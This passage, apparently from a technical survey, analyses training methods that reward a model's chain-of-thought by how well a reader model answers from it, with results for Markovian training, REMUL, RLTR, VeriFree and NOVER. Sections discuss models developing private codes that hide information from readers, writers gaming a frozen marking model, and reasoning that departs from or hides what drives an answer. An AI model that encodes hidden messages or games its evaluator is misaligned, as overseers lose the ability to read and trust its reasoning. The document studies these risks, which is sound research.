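$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[A_i \ln u_\theta(r_i \mid q) + \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid r_i)\Big] + 0.1\, D_{\text{KL}}(u_\theta \,\|\, u').$$

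The first part makes texts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, treating each advantage $A_i$ as a fixed number. The second trains the reader to give the correct answer after the texts it received. The third penalizes the trained writer for moving its word probabilities away from those of the original model $u'$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The second part is there because of the shared weights. The policy-gradient identity used for the earlier systems assumed that a text's score does not depend on the weights in training. Here it does, and the product rule adds a term:

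$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R_\theta(r)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(r)\, \nabla_\theta \ln u_\theta(r \mid q) + \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid r)\big].$$

The baseline drops out of the added term because it is frozen and has no gradient. Viteri and colleagues give the two terms equal weight.

To see one update, suppose the model writes four texts and the baseline's log-probability is −1.5.

| Text | Probability of the correct answer | Log-probability | Reward | Advantage |
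|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | −0.2 | 1.3 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.20 | −1.6 | −0.1 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −1.36 |

The average reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.81, so the first text's advantage is (1.3 − 0.3) / 0.81, or 1.24. The update makes the first two texts more likely, pushing the first about twice as strongly as the second.

The baseline has no effect on any of this. Without it, the four scores would be the raw log-probabilities, whose average is −1.2, and the first text would still be 1.0 above average. In general, if every text in the batch has the same baseline $b$, then

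$$\frac{(x_i - b) - (\bar{x} - b)}{\sigma} = \frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{\sigma},$$

where $x_i$ is a text's log-probability, $\bar{x}$ the average and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, which subtracting a constant does not change. A baseline would matter in a batch of different questions, where it could correct for some being harder than others. It also mattered in the earlier version, which compared each reward with past rewards from other questions. With one question per batch, the model simply learns to write texts that make the correct answer probable, and how well the original model did is irrelevant.

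### Accuracy with and without the question

For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained a second version of the model in which the reader still sees the question. Their tasks were GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems), SVAMP (simpler word problems), the fifteen-number sums, ARC-Challenge and MMLU. The last column below gives Meta's published scores for the same model, from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

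| Task | Untrained | Trained, question hidden | Trained, question visible | Meta's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% | 84.5% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% | 69.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% | 83.4% |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% | none |
| Fifteen-number sums | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | none |

Hiding the question lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average, which Viteri and colleagues summarize as three to four points. The average is misleading because nearly all of the drop comes from two tasks. Accuracy fell by 13.2 points on MMLU and 6.2 on GSM8K, while on the other three tasks it rose or fell by about one point, well within the margin of error.

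The GSM8K difference may also be partly luck. Its margin of error, 2.7 points on each score, is about what sampling 1,319 test questions would produce by itself, so it leaves out variation between training runs. In the earlier version, three runs of the same method on GSM8K ended at 58.2%, 62.9% and 69.1%, a wider spread than the six-point difference between the two trained models. The best of those runs, with the question hidden, also scored higher than the later model that could see the question, although the training methods differed.

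A loss of 13 points on MMLU is harder to dismiss, but it is odd because MMLU is multiple choice. A model that knows the answer can write "The answer is C" in a few tokens, and the reader could then copy the letter, so the restricted model would score as well as the other one. The gap therefore reflects how well training worked more than how much a short text can hold. Perhaps the writer often ran out of room before it chose an option. A better-trained writer could close the gap by stating the letter every time, which would improve the score without improving the explanation.

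Results on a sixth task, continuing a Wikipedia article, also suggest that the quality of training matters a lot. The log-probability of the real continuation rose from −3.20 in the untrained model to −2.56 after training with the opening of the article hidden, but only to −2.90 with it visible. A model can ignore extra information, so with perfect training, seeing the opening could not make it do worse. Viteri and colleagues call the unrestricted model an "upper bound" in their conference abstract, which is too strong because the restricted model beat it on three of six tasks.

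### What the untrained scores measure

Llama's starting score of 19.6% on GSM8K understates the original model's mathematical ability, so the rise to 57.1% does not show a large gain in that ability. Meta reports 84.5% for the original model with eight worked examples in the prompt, and *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) measured 85.7%. Both of Viteri's trained versions score more than 20 points below the original model.

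Viteri and colleagues do not say exactly how they measured the untrained scores, but their sample texts make the reason for those scores fairly clear. The model has a limited number of tokens for its text, and the untrained model uses them poorly. In one GSM8K question, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the task is to find the difference. The untrained model restated the problem, set up the equation 10x = 120 and stopped after about 70 words. The trained model divided 120 by 10, subtracted 12 from 120 and concluded that the difference was 108 pounds.

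Before training, the reasoning text for a fifteen-number sum was general advice, such as adding the numbers in groups of two or three, and contained none of the numbers themselves. A reader without the question could not work out the sum from it, which fits the 1% score.

Two other figures support the same conclusion. The untrained MMLU score of 21.4% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model must often have failed to produce a valid answer. In the earlier version of the paper, the same Llama model scored 35.9% on GSM8K before training, 16 points higher than in the final version. That difference must come from the set-up, such as the prompt or how much the model could write.

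The untrained scores therefore seem to measure how well Llama performs with a tight limit and no question before any training. Much of the improvement comes from the model learning to finish within the limit and include the necessary information in its text. On MMLU, training with the question visible brought the model back to 68.7%, close to Meta's 69.4% for answers without written reasoning. The comparison between the two trained versions is still sound because they worked under similar conditions. But anyone considering the method for GSM8K would have to compare its 57.1% with the ordinary model's score of about 85%, although the ordinary model was also allowed to write more.

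The method also worked on a second model, Qwen3 4B, though not on every task. Its score rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K and from 39.8% to 85.0% on ARC-Challenge. On the fifteen-number sums, which Llama had almost mastered, Qwen went from 0% to 0.5%. Reinforcement learning can only reward useful texts that the model already sometimes produces, and Qwen may never have produced one for these sums.

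### Changes to the recipe

Viteri and colleagues repeated the training with parts of the method changed. All the variants below hide the question except the last.

| Variant | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | SVAMP | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 57.1% | 55.5% | 79.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% |
| No added gradient for the reader | 62.2% | 46.6% | 79.3% | 40.7% | 81.0% |
| Training only on unusually good texts | 61.6% | 53.2% | 65.6% | 38.7% | 76.0% |
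| Comparison with a running average of past rewards | 0% | 23.8% | 26.5% | 0% | 97.5% |
| "Unnorm" | 56.2% | 62.8% | 74.8% | 43.3% | 99.0% |
| Question visible | 63.3% | 68.7% | 78.6% | 43.3% | 97.0% |

Comparing texts about the same question made the biggest difference. When a running average of past rewards replaced that comparison, training collapsed on GSM8K and SVAMP and achieved little on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. One likely reason is that a poor text about an easy question can still beat the running average, so the model learns from the question's difficulty instead of the text's quality.

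Training the reader added 17 points on the sums and nine on MMLU, but the model did five points better on GSM8K without it. Training only on texts whose reward was at least one standard deviation above the running average also beat the main method on GSM8K but did much worse on the sums. On GSM8K, both variants came within two points of the model that could see the question.

The "Unnorm" variant appears to drop the frozen baseline from the reward, since Viteri and colleagues call rewards measured against that baseline "normalized". If so, it should be equivalent to the main method, because the baseline cancels. But it scored seven points higher on MMLU and five points lower on ARC-Challenge, so chance alone would be enough to move a score that far. Hiding the question would then lower the MMLU score by between about six and 13 points, depending on which of the two equivalent runs is used.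 All the variants with a hidden question scored below the unrestricted model on MMLU, so hiding the question probably does lower the score.

### Could the model use a private code?

In Markovian training, the reader learns together with the writer, so label encoding is again a risk, as it was with Lei's selectors in 2016. The earlier version used a frozen reader, so a code could work only if the original model could already decode it.

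Viteri and colleagues argue that three features of their method discourage codes: the limit on the text's length, the penalty for drifting from the original model, and the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions near its starting point.

The length limit is a persuasive safeguard only on Wikipedia. In the earlier version, the model read 200 tokens of an article, wrote at most 50 and then had to predict the next 100. Fifty tokens could not hold the whole passage, or the whole continuation if the model had guessed it. For GSM8K the limit was 150 tokens, which is ample for an answer of one or two tokens and enough for most of the questions. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical argument requires the text to be shorter than what the model has to predict from it. For the other tasks, they rely on the observation that the model did not learn to write the answer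 straight away because it had trouble finding it without working through the steps. That protection depends on the model being weak, so it should hold for an 8-billion-parameter model adding fifteen numbers but fail on questions that the model can answer at once.

The drift penalty keeps the text looking like ordinary English, but it hardly discourages a code made of ordinary phrases. Suppose the writer used four opening phrases to signal the four options of an MMLU question, and the original model used each phrase a quarter of the time. Always choosing the phrase that matches the answer would add $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ to the divergence, and so about 0.14 to the penalty. Raising the reader's probability for the correct option from 25% to nearly 100% would improve the log-probability by about 1.39, ten times the added penalty. The comparison is rough, because the method rescales its rewards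 before using them. A gibberish code would be penalized far more. Twenty tokens that each had a 1 in 100,000 chance under the original model would add about 230 to the divergence and 23 to the penalty.

The argument from gradient descent is stronger than it may sound, because no phrase has a private meaning at the start of training. If the writer happens to open with "First" when the answer is A, it gets no extra reward until the reader has learned the connection, and the reader can't learn it until the writer uses the phrase consistently. A plainly written running total helps from the start. However, the same reasoning would imply that jointly trained selectors don't develop codes, and some did, including the one that kept a hyphen from a negative beer review.

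### Testing the texts on other models

To check for codes directly, Viteri and colleagues gave Llama's texts to three models that had taken no part in the training: Mistral 7B, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 Mini, and GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. Each model scored the correct answer using Llama's text. On both Wikipedia and GSM8K, their scores rose along with Llama's own as training went on. Viteri and colleagues also reversed the roles in another run, where Llama scored the correct answer using texts from a Mistral model in training.

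This is good evidence against a private code, because the outside models had no chance to learn one and GPT-2 is unlikely to work out a sophisticated hidden message. However, Viteri and colleagues introduced this test when their reader was still frozen, and a code is more likely to develop once the reader can learn.

The test cannot detect a plainly stated answer. The frog text ends with "the largest frog weighs 108 more pounds than the smallest frog", and GPT-2 can copy 108 without being able to divide 120 by 10. In the earlier version, the share of GSM8K texts that contained the correct answer word for word rose steadily during training, so some of the improvement in the outside models' scores must come from these stated answers.

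On Wikipedia, the texts transfer for a different reason. In one example, a passage about Boones Mill, Virginia, broke off at "the town has". The untrained model wrote generic praise of the town's history and scenery. The trained model copied a few phrases from the passage, including the unfinished sentence, and arranged them so that its output reached the token limit exactly at "the town has". This makes the real continuation easier for any language model to predict. The trained model's text is an efficient extract from the article, much like one a selector would choose, and involves no reasoning.

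### What happens when someone damages the text

Viteri and colleagues also damaged the reasoning texts, building on tests by Lanham's group. They deleted characters, replaced them at random, changed digits and cut off parts of the text, all to varying degrees. On ARC-Challenge, the model trained without the question lost 25.0 points more than the one trained with it. On the fifteen-number sums, it lost 1.5 points less. Viteri and colleagues conclude that Markovian training generally makes a model rely more on what it writes.

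Much of this difference would appear even if training had changed nothing about the texts. If both models wrote the same text about an ARC question and someone erased all of it, the reader without the question would have to guess among the options, and its accuracy would fall from about 80% to 25%. The other reader would still have the question, and judging by Meta's score, Llama can answer most ARC questions without help. The difference could easily be 50 points in this extreme case, so a difference of 25 points with milder damage is not surprising.

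The result on the sums also fits this explanation. Llama can't add fifteen numbers in one step, so restoring the question helps little when the running totals are gone. Both models depend on the text for the same reason as the models in Xin's box puzzle, and hiding the question makes almost no difference. The results on both tasks are what we would expect if the test mainly measured how useful the question is without the text.

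Earlier versions of the paper used other tests, which also had problems. The first compared the effects of damage on trained and untrained texts. When the damage is total, both texts are equally useless and the measure becomes the reward that the model trained on, so any model that had learned anything would pass.

The next test was better. It used the same text with and without the question and measured how much more the damage hurt when the question was absent:

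$$m = \big[\ln p(a \mid r) - \ln p(a \mid \tilde r)\big] - \big[\ln p(a \mid q, r) - \ln p(a \mid q, \tilde r)\big],$$

where $\tilde r$ is the damaged text. This number rose during training. But an untrained text that consists of general advice about addition has nothing to lose, so without the question the damage costs about zero. After training, the text contains the totals, and the damage might cost 3 without the question and 1 with it, in which case $m$ goes from about zero to 2. The increase shows that the text has become informative, which the reward already measured. A comparison that hid the question from both trained models at test time and then damaged both sets of texts would come closer to showing whether the training made one set more essential than the other.

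Early in Mistral's training, damaging its reasoning texts about sums slightly improved the predictions. Later, but well before training had finished, cutting just the last tenth of the text began to hurt them, which shows that the predictor relied on the end of the text. Viteri and colleagues take this to mean that the model puts crucial steps or intermediate conclusions there. But the total is also at the end, so a predictor that only copied the last number would produce the same result.

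### What Viteri and colleagues claim

They say openly that they aim for less than faithfulness. They want the text to be "informative", which amounts to sufficiency, but don't require it to mirror everything that happens inside the model. They add that they know of no definition of faithfulness precise enough to serve as a training objective.

The earlier version says that changing the text "necessarily changes the final prediction", but hiding the question does not guarantee this. In one sample, Llama adds fifteen numbers in order and ends with "The answer is 761." Changing an early total from 83 to 93 would make the derivation wrong, but a reader could still copy 761 from the last line.

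Sufficient texts can still be useful to a person who checks them. One of the trained Mistral texts gave 609 + 95 as 694 and ended with a total of 814 instead of 824, an error that anyone who reads the steps can find.

Viteri and colleagues also connect their method to a thought experiment about a model that guards a diamond with a camera. The model can accurately predict future camera frames, and its owners want to know whether the diamond is still there, even if a thief has tampered with the camera. Training the model to write messages that help a person predict the frames avoids defining truth, because anyone can check a prediction against the next frame. But the owners may still not learn whether the diamond is gone, since a message can help a person predict a faked picture perfectly without mentioning the theft. Viteri and colleagues accept that their approach leans towards reporting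 what a human observer would conclude from the pictures.

They have not tested the method on conversations or on longer sequences of actions, where the text would have to serve as the model's memory from one step to the next. They also have not tested whether people can predict the answers from the texts, as Jain and colleagues did with their extracts. They suggest that people's success at this could become part of the reward, but so far all their evidence that the texts are readable comes from other language models.

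## Rewarding reasoning by how well a second model answers from it

Markovian training rewards a model for writing text from which a reader model that can't see the question assigns high probability to the correct answer. Since 2025, other groups have also trained writer models on a reader model's success, but they used different readers, gave them different inputs and often had other aims.

Three papers aim for reasoning that another model can follow. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (Gambashidze, Pengyi et al., 2025) trains a model to predict which of two computer-generated images people would prefer. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu et al., 2026) introduces REMUL, which rewards a model when three others can continue its partial reasoning and reach the same answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Lee,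 Abbasloo et al., 2026) introduces RLTR, in which a smaller model has to finish the solution correctly.

Other researchers mainly wanted to train models on questions that a fixed rule marks poorly, such as those in law or biology, where many wordings may be right. Three methods avoid marking answers by measuring how probable a reference answer becomes after the reasoning: VeriFree, from *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025); *NOVER* (2025); and the method in *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026).

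| System | Reader | Does the reader learn? | Text it receives | Sees the question? | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian training | The writer itself | Yes | All of it | No | Log-probability of the correct answer |
| Listener-Rewarded Thinking | A separate vision-language model | No | All but the final answer | Yes, with the images | Probability of the correct image, above 0.5 |
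| REMUL | Three models from different families | No | First 25%, 50% and 75% | Yes | Agreement with the writer's answer |
| RLTR | A smaller model | No | First 30 to 90% | Yes | A correct answer |
| VeriFree | The writer itself | Yes | All but the final answer | Yes | Probability of the correct answer |
| NOVER | A copy that lags behind the writer | Periodically | All but the final answer | Yes | Rank by probability of the correct answer |
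| GeneralThinker | The writer itself | Yes | All but the final answer | Yes | Log-probability of the correct answer |

Only Markovian training makes the text a bottleneck, because every other reader in the table also has the question and may be able to answer it without the text. REMUL and RLTR cut the text short, which stops a reader from copying the answer from the last line. But a writer could still put the answer in the first line, which every shortened version would include.

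### A frozen listener for image preferences

Gambashidze and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes images as well as text. After ordinary reinforcement learning, they gave its reasoning to a frozen model and compared how the two scored the images. The further apart the scores were, the less accurate the trained model was. So they made the frozen model's opinion part of the reward:

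$$R = R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\, R_{\text{correct}} + 0.5 \max(0,\; p - 0.5).$$

The first term is 1 for correctly formatted output, and $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 if the writer picks the image that people preferred. The reader's probability for that image is $p$. If $p$ is 0.8, the last term adds 0.15 to the reward. It adds at most 0.25, which is half the reward for a correct choice by the writer. When $p$ is below 0.5, the last term adds nothing, whether $p$ is 0.45 or 0.05.

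The reader receives both images and the prompt used to generate them, but not the writer's final answer. It can therefore judge the images for itself. The reasoning may also name the better image before the final answer, in which case removing the answer wouldn't hide the writer's choice.

The listener reward raised accuracy only from 67.2% to 67.4% on ImageReward, a test set of images from early generators much like those in the training data. It helped more on images from newer systems such as DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, raising accuracy from 72% to 76% (each ±1.2 points) on 5,139 pairs where people largely agreed.

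The most informative test replaced the writer's reasoning with the fixed sentence "I have finished thinking." The ordinary model scored 73%, about the same as with its reasoning. The listener-trained model fell from 76% to 70%, so its answers had come to depend on its text even though it could still see the images. The models differ partly because the listener-trained model is slightly worse without any reasoning, but its six-point drop is well outside the margin of error. Another language model judged that the listener-trained model contradicted its own reasoning in 8.3% of cases, compared with 10.1% for the ordinary model.

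### REMUL: rewarding agreement

Sivakumaran and colleagues cut the writer's reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines. They give each piece, along with the question, to three frozen models of about 14 billion parameters: Qwen3, Phi-4 and Ministral 3. Each continues the reasoning to an answer of its own. The writer, which starts as either Qwen3 or Phi-4, earns a point for every match with its own answer $\hat a$:

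$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathbb{1}\,[\,a_{ij} = \hat a\,],$$

where $a_{ij}$ is reader $i$'s answer from piece $j$. The score runs from 0 to 9, and the correct answer plays no part in it. If all three readers make the writer's mistake every time, the writer gets nine points. Because the readers have the question, it can also raise its score by adopting whichever answer they would give anyway.

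Sivakumaran and colleagues argue that an explanation is faithful if it leads a listener to the speaker's answer without showing that answer. This criterion is closer to sufficiency than to faithfulness.

They also use tests that don't involve the readers. In the main one, they add a hint such as "I think the answer is Option A" to each question. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint, and they count how often it does. The table shows the change in percentage points from the untrained model, averaged over four reasoning benchmarks.

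| Training | Qwen3 accuracy | Qwen3 hints acknowledged | Phi-4 accuracy | Phi-4 hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | −3.2 | +4.1 | −2.2 | +3.7 |
| Correctness only | +2.8 | −2.3 | +3.1 | −1.4 |
| Both in one reward | −1.5 | −2.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| REMUL: agreement, then fine-tuning on answers | +1.8 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +2.5 |

Rewarding agreement alone made the models acknowledge more hints but lowered their accuracy. Models trained with a single reward combining agreement and correctness did worse than the untrained model on every average. During that training, the agreement part of the reward rose slowly while the correctness part stagnated.

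REMUL therefore trains for correctness in a separate step. After the reinforcement learning, Sivakumaran and colleagues fit a small set of additional weights to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in \mathcal{A}} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q,\, y_{<t}),$$

where $y$ is the whole output and $\mathcal{A}$ covers only the tokens of the final answer. The model receives the reasoning as input, but the loss ignores how probable the reasoning itself was. This step can thus correct the answers without directly pushing the model towards different reasoning. They then merge the additional weights into the model.

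The drawback of the repair is that when the reasoning points to a wrong answer, the loss still pushes the model towards the correct one, which teaches it to depart from its reasoning. The damage seems limited. Another test forces the model to answer early and measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the reasoning it needs before it can answer. Agreement-only training raised Qwen3's average on this test by 0.054, and 0.033 of that gain remained after the repair.

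The gains on hints are less solid than the averages suggest, because two of the four benchmarks have few cases. On one with 120 questions, Qwen3 acknowledged the hint in 34 of 60 changed answers before training (56.7%) and 35 of 59 after (59.3%). On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, the count went from 63 of 100 to 64 of 99. Agreement-only training raised the FOLIO rate to 67.1% (57 of 85) because the model changed its answer less often, which is good, but it acknowledged fewer hints than before training.

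A model can also acknowledge more hints because it defers to people more. The test looks for phrases such as "You're right" and "I agree", which a deferential model would use often. Sivakumaran and colleagues checked for this and found that Qwen3 switched to the suggested answer in 41.8% of cases after REMUL, up from 38.6%.

### RLTR: finishing someone else's solution

RLTR rewards correct answers instead of agreement. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 3,000 competition mathematics problems. For each solution they keep a random share between 30 and 90%, and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct continues from there. The full reward is

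$$R = 0.1\, R_{\text{own}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{transfer}},$$

where $R_{\text{own}}$ is 1 if the writer's own answer is correct and $R_{\text{transfer}}$ is 1 if the smaller model's is. The smaller model's success therefore counts ten times as much as the writer's. If the problem is so easy that the smaller model always solves it unaided, every text earns the same transfer reward and training learns nothing from it. The reward carries information only about problems that the reader solves with some texts and not with others.

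The table compares RLTR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only the writer's own answer and formatting. The first figure in each cell is the average accuracy of a single attempt, and the second is the accuracy of a vote, meaning the most common answer among 64 attempts.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RLTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.0%, 82.6% | 76.2%, 82.2% | 77.0%, 84.2% |
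| GSM8K | 89.1%, 93.3% | 89.4%, 92.9% | 92.0%, 94.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 46.2%, 60.8% | 52.8%, 61.7% | 53.5%, 67.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8%, 16.7% | 11.6%, 18.9% | 14.8%, 21.1% |

RLTR leads throughout, mostly by modest amounts. The abstract reports a 3.6-point lead on MATH-500 in the vote over 64 attempts, but the detailed results show a 2.0-point lead there and 3.6 points for 16 attempts. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 2.2-point lead in the vote amounts to two more correct results out of 90 over three repetitions. The reduction in training steps is clearer. RLTR reached 76.2% on MATH-500 after 40 steps, while ordinary reinforcement learning needed 100, and running the second model added only about 7% overhead to each step.

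These results provide little evidence about how the text relates to the answer, because Lee and colleagues mainly wanted robust solutions and measured accuracy. They did find that the smaller model solved more problems from RLTR's partial solutions than from the ordinary model's, whether they kept 10% of the text or 90%, but this smaller model had also supplied the reward.

The method also did worse with Llama models. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a smaller Llama as the reader, its single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 was 45.0%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. RLTR still scored higher with voting over 64 attempts, by 63.4% to 59.8%.

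### Replacing the marker with a probability

VeriFree starts from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the model writes a text $r$, samples an answer $\hat a$ and gets a mark of 1 or 0. Suppose that exactly one string, $a$, counts as correct. The average mark over many sampled answers is then the probability of that string:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, r)}\big[\mathbb{1}[\hat a = a]\big] = \pi_\theta(a \mid q, r).$$

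Zhou and colleagues use this probability directly as the reward, so they no longer need to sample an answer or mark it. They prove that the resulting gradient is no noisier than before. The formula still includes the question $q$ because they wanted to reproduce the usual reward with less computation, and that reward also comes from a model that sees the question.

They trained Qwen3 models on general questions and compared VeriFree with a reward from a separate marking model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, VeriFree raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 59.8% to 67.2%, while the marking model raised it to 65.9%. The two methods scored almost the same on smaller models. The advantage may not carry over to other models. In *DARL*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared methods on Qwen2.5-7B over six benchmarks. VeriFree averaged 45.5%, a rule-based reward 48.8%, and RLPR,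 a related method that averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens, 50.0%. Huang and colleagues object that rewards of this kind make a model's answers stick too closely to the wording of the reference answer.

Zhou and colleagues also point out that some likelihood rewards can teach a model to give answers that contradict its reasoning. Methods that reward the log-probability of the reference answer usually include a second term that trains the model to give that answer after every text, at full strength. If a text concludes that 7 apples are left but the correct answer is 6, these methods would teach the model to reason its way to 7 and then answer 6. VeriFree multiplies the second term by the probability of the reference answer, so if the model gives 6 a probability of 0.02 after the faulty text, the term has only a fiftieth of its full strength. Markovian training uses the full-strength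 version, and REMUL's repair step carries a similar risk.

NOVER ranks several reasoning texts for the same question by how probable they make each token of the reference answer, adjusted for the text's length. It also gives a bonus to texts that are shorter and better than others in the group. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.3% when trained with NOVER separately on seven kinds of task, including translation and story writing, compared with 38.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers.

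Piao and Park add a word-level signal to the log-probability reward. They put the correct answer in the prompt and give more credit to words in the reasoning that become more probable than they were for the original model without the answer. Models trained this way averaged 34.0% across seven mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 31.5% for both a plain likelihood reward and a right-or-wrong reward. The method may also teach the model to write as if it had known the answer from the start, which would make its reasoning more like a justification than a record of how it found the answer.

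### What the reward misses when the reader has the question

Suppose a train leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes, and the question is when it arrives. The answer is 16:25. The probabilities below are invented, and their natural logarithms are in brackets.

| Reasoning text | Reader with the question | Reader without the question |
|---|---|---|
| "The train arrives 35 minutes after 15:50." | 0.96 (−0.04) | 0.94 (−0.06) |
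| "Convert the journey time to hours and minutes, then add it to the departure time." | 0.96 (−0.04) | 0.001 (−6.9) |

A reader that sees the question finds 16:25 easily after either text, so both texts earn the same reward. Training compares each text's reward with the average for the question, so it favors neither. The second text is almost no help to a reader that doesn't see the question, so it earns much less than the first, and training strongly favors the first. If the question were too hard to answer without the reasoning, the two readers would produce more similar rewards, because even the reader that sees the question would need the steps.

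In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical proofs, rewarding the log-probability of the reference proof given both the problem and the model's reasoning. The reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about nine, including the formatting marks. The reference proofs were then as probable as they were under a model the team had fine-tuned to write proofs with no reasoning at all. The trained model didn't need the nine tokens because it could see the problem. A predictor that saw only those tokens could hardly work out which theorem to prove.

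This happened because longer reasoning initially made the reference answers less probable, so the reward favored shortening it. Penalties for short reasoning prevented the collapse but made the results worse. On mathematics problems with short answers, where the model needed the reasoning to find the answer, the reasoning also shrank at first but soon recovered. The same Llama model ended with about 300 tokens of reasoning and 43.3% accuracy, compared with 42.7% when trained with a right-or-wrong reward.

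Rewarding the plain probability, as VeriFree does, did not shorten the reasoning on proofs, but it barely improved the model. If each token of a 200-token proof has a probability of 0.8, the whole proof has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. Rewards that small differ too little to train on, whereas its logarithm, −44.6, is still usable.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to make sure a verifier can deduce the same answer from its reasoning. The verifier also receives the question, and the prompt doesn't change whether the verifier can work out the answer from the question alone.

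### Should the reader learn?

Freezing the reader prevents it from learning a private code along with the writer during training. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that, more generally, models and their evaluators may adapt to one another while performance on independent measures stalls or declines.

But a frozen reader's weaknesses don't change either. The writer makes thousands of attempts against the same model, and any wording that raises that model's score keeps being rewarded. In an example from NOVER's experiments, where a model marked the answers, the writer learned to sketch the first steps and prompt the marking model to complete the calculation. The marking model then solved the problem itself and gave the writer credit.

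RLTR's results also depend on which frozen reader is used. With a Llama reader about the same size as the usual Qwen reader, the Qwen writer reached 74.0% on MATH-500, compared with 77.0% with the Qwen reader and 76.2% with ordinary reinforcement learning. The method may work best when the writer and reader come from the same model family and so behave similarly. The Llama model may also be worse at mathematics, although a smaller Qwen reader gave 77.6%.

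REMUL's readers come from three model families, which should make such quirks less useful to exploit, because a text has to work on all of them. When Sivakumaran and colleagues used three copies of the writer's original model instead, accuracy hardly changed, but the share of hints the writer acknowledged was about two points lower on the two benchmarks they tried. With one randomly chosen reader at a time, accuracy fell slightly below that of the untrained model. Using varied readers or freezing them does not discourage the writer from stating its answer plainly in the text.

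Training against a frozen reader can also become unstable. In NOVER's experiments, some runs with a frozen reader produced long, garbled texts, and in others the reasoning shrank to almost nothing, such as a single keyword naming the problem's subject. The paper attributes these failures to the growing mismatch between the reader and the writer, and updating the reader reduced the problem considerably. Stable training also required the bonus for short, effective texts and a rule that badly formatted output gets no reward. Lee and colleagues saw no such failure with a frozen reader, possibly because the runs they compare lasted 100 steps or fewer, while NOVER's lasted up to 5,000.

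NOVER's scorer moves a tenth of the way towards the writer every 100 steps:

$$\theta_{\text{scorer}} \leftarrow 0.9\, \theta_{\text{scorer}} + 0.1\, \theta_{\text{writer}}.$$

The scorer is frozen between updates, so the writer can't immediately change how it scores. Over 5,000 steps, however, the 50 updates reduce the original scorer's weight to $0.9^{50}$, or about half a percent, so a code could still develop between the writer and the scorer, but more slowly.

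## Blocking attention from the answer to the question within one model

Hiding the question from the answer predictor usually requires a second model or a second pass. In 2026, two groups tried to do this within a single pass. Their models can attend to the question while writing the reasoning, but only to the reasoning while writing the answer.

Language models keep an internal state for every token, a long list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. Attention is the operation that lets a token's state take in information from the states of earlier tokens. For token $i$, the network gives every token $j$ up to that point a score $z_{ij}$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

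$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{z_{ik}}}.$$

Setting an attention score to $-\infty$ makes its weight zero. A mask that does this whenever position $i$ is in the answer and position $j$ is in the question stops the answer from attending directly to the question.

Blocking attention from the answer to the question is weaker than deleting the question and rereading the text. The model computed the states of the reasoning tokens with access to the question, and the mask does not change those states, so they can hold information that the words do not express. After a deletion, the answer has probability $p(a \mid r)$, where $r$ is the reasoning text. Under the mask it has probability $p(a \mid h)$, where the states $h$ depend on both $r$ and the question $q$. For example, suppose the question asks for the sum 17 + 25 + 8 + 40 + 36 and the reasoning text is "Add the numbers one at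 a time and keep a running total." A reader with only those words has to guess. A masked model might still answer 126, because the states at "running total" could contain the five numbers or even their sum.

### What the internal states can hold

Training under such a mask can teach a model to store hidden material in this way. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) did this deliberately to save computation. The method puts a special token after each instruction and masks the instruction from everything after the token. The token is the same every time, so its text carries no information about the instruction, but its internal state can vary with the instruction. In a test on unfamiliar instructions with ChatGPT as the judge, the masked LLaMA-7B model's output was preferred to an unmasked model's 49.7% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. A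 model that never received the instruction scored 25.4%.

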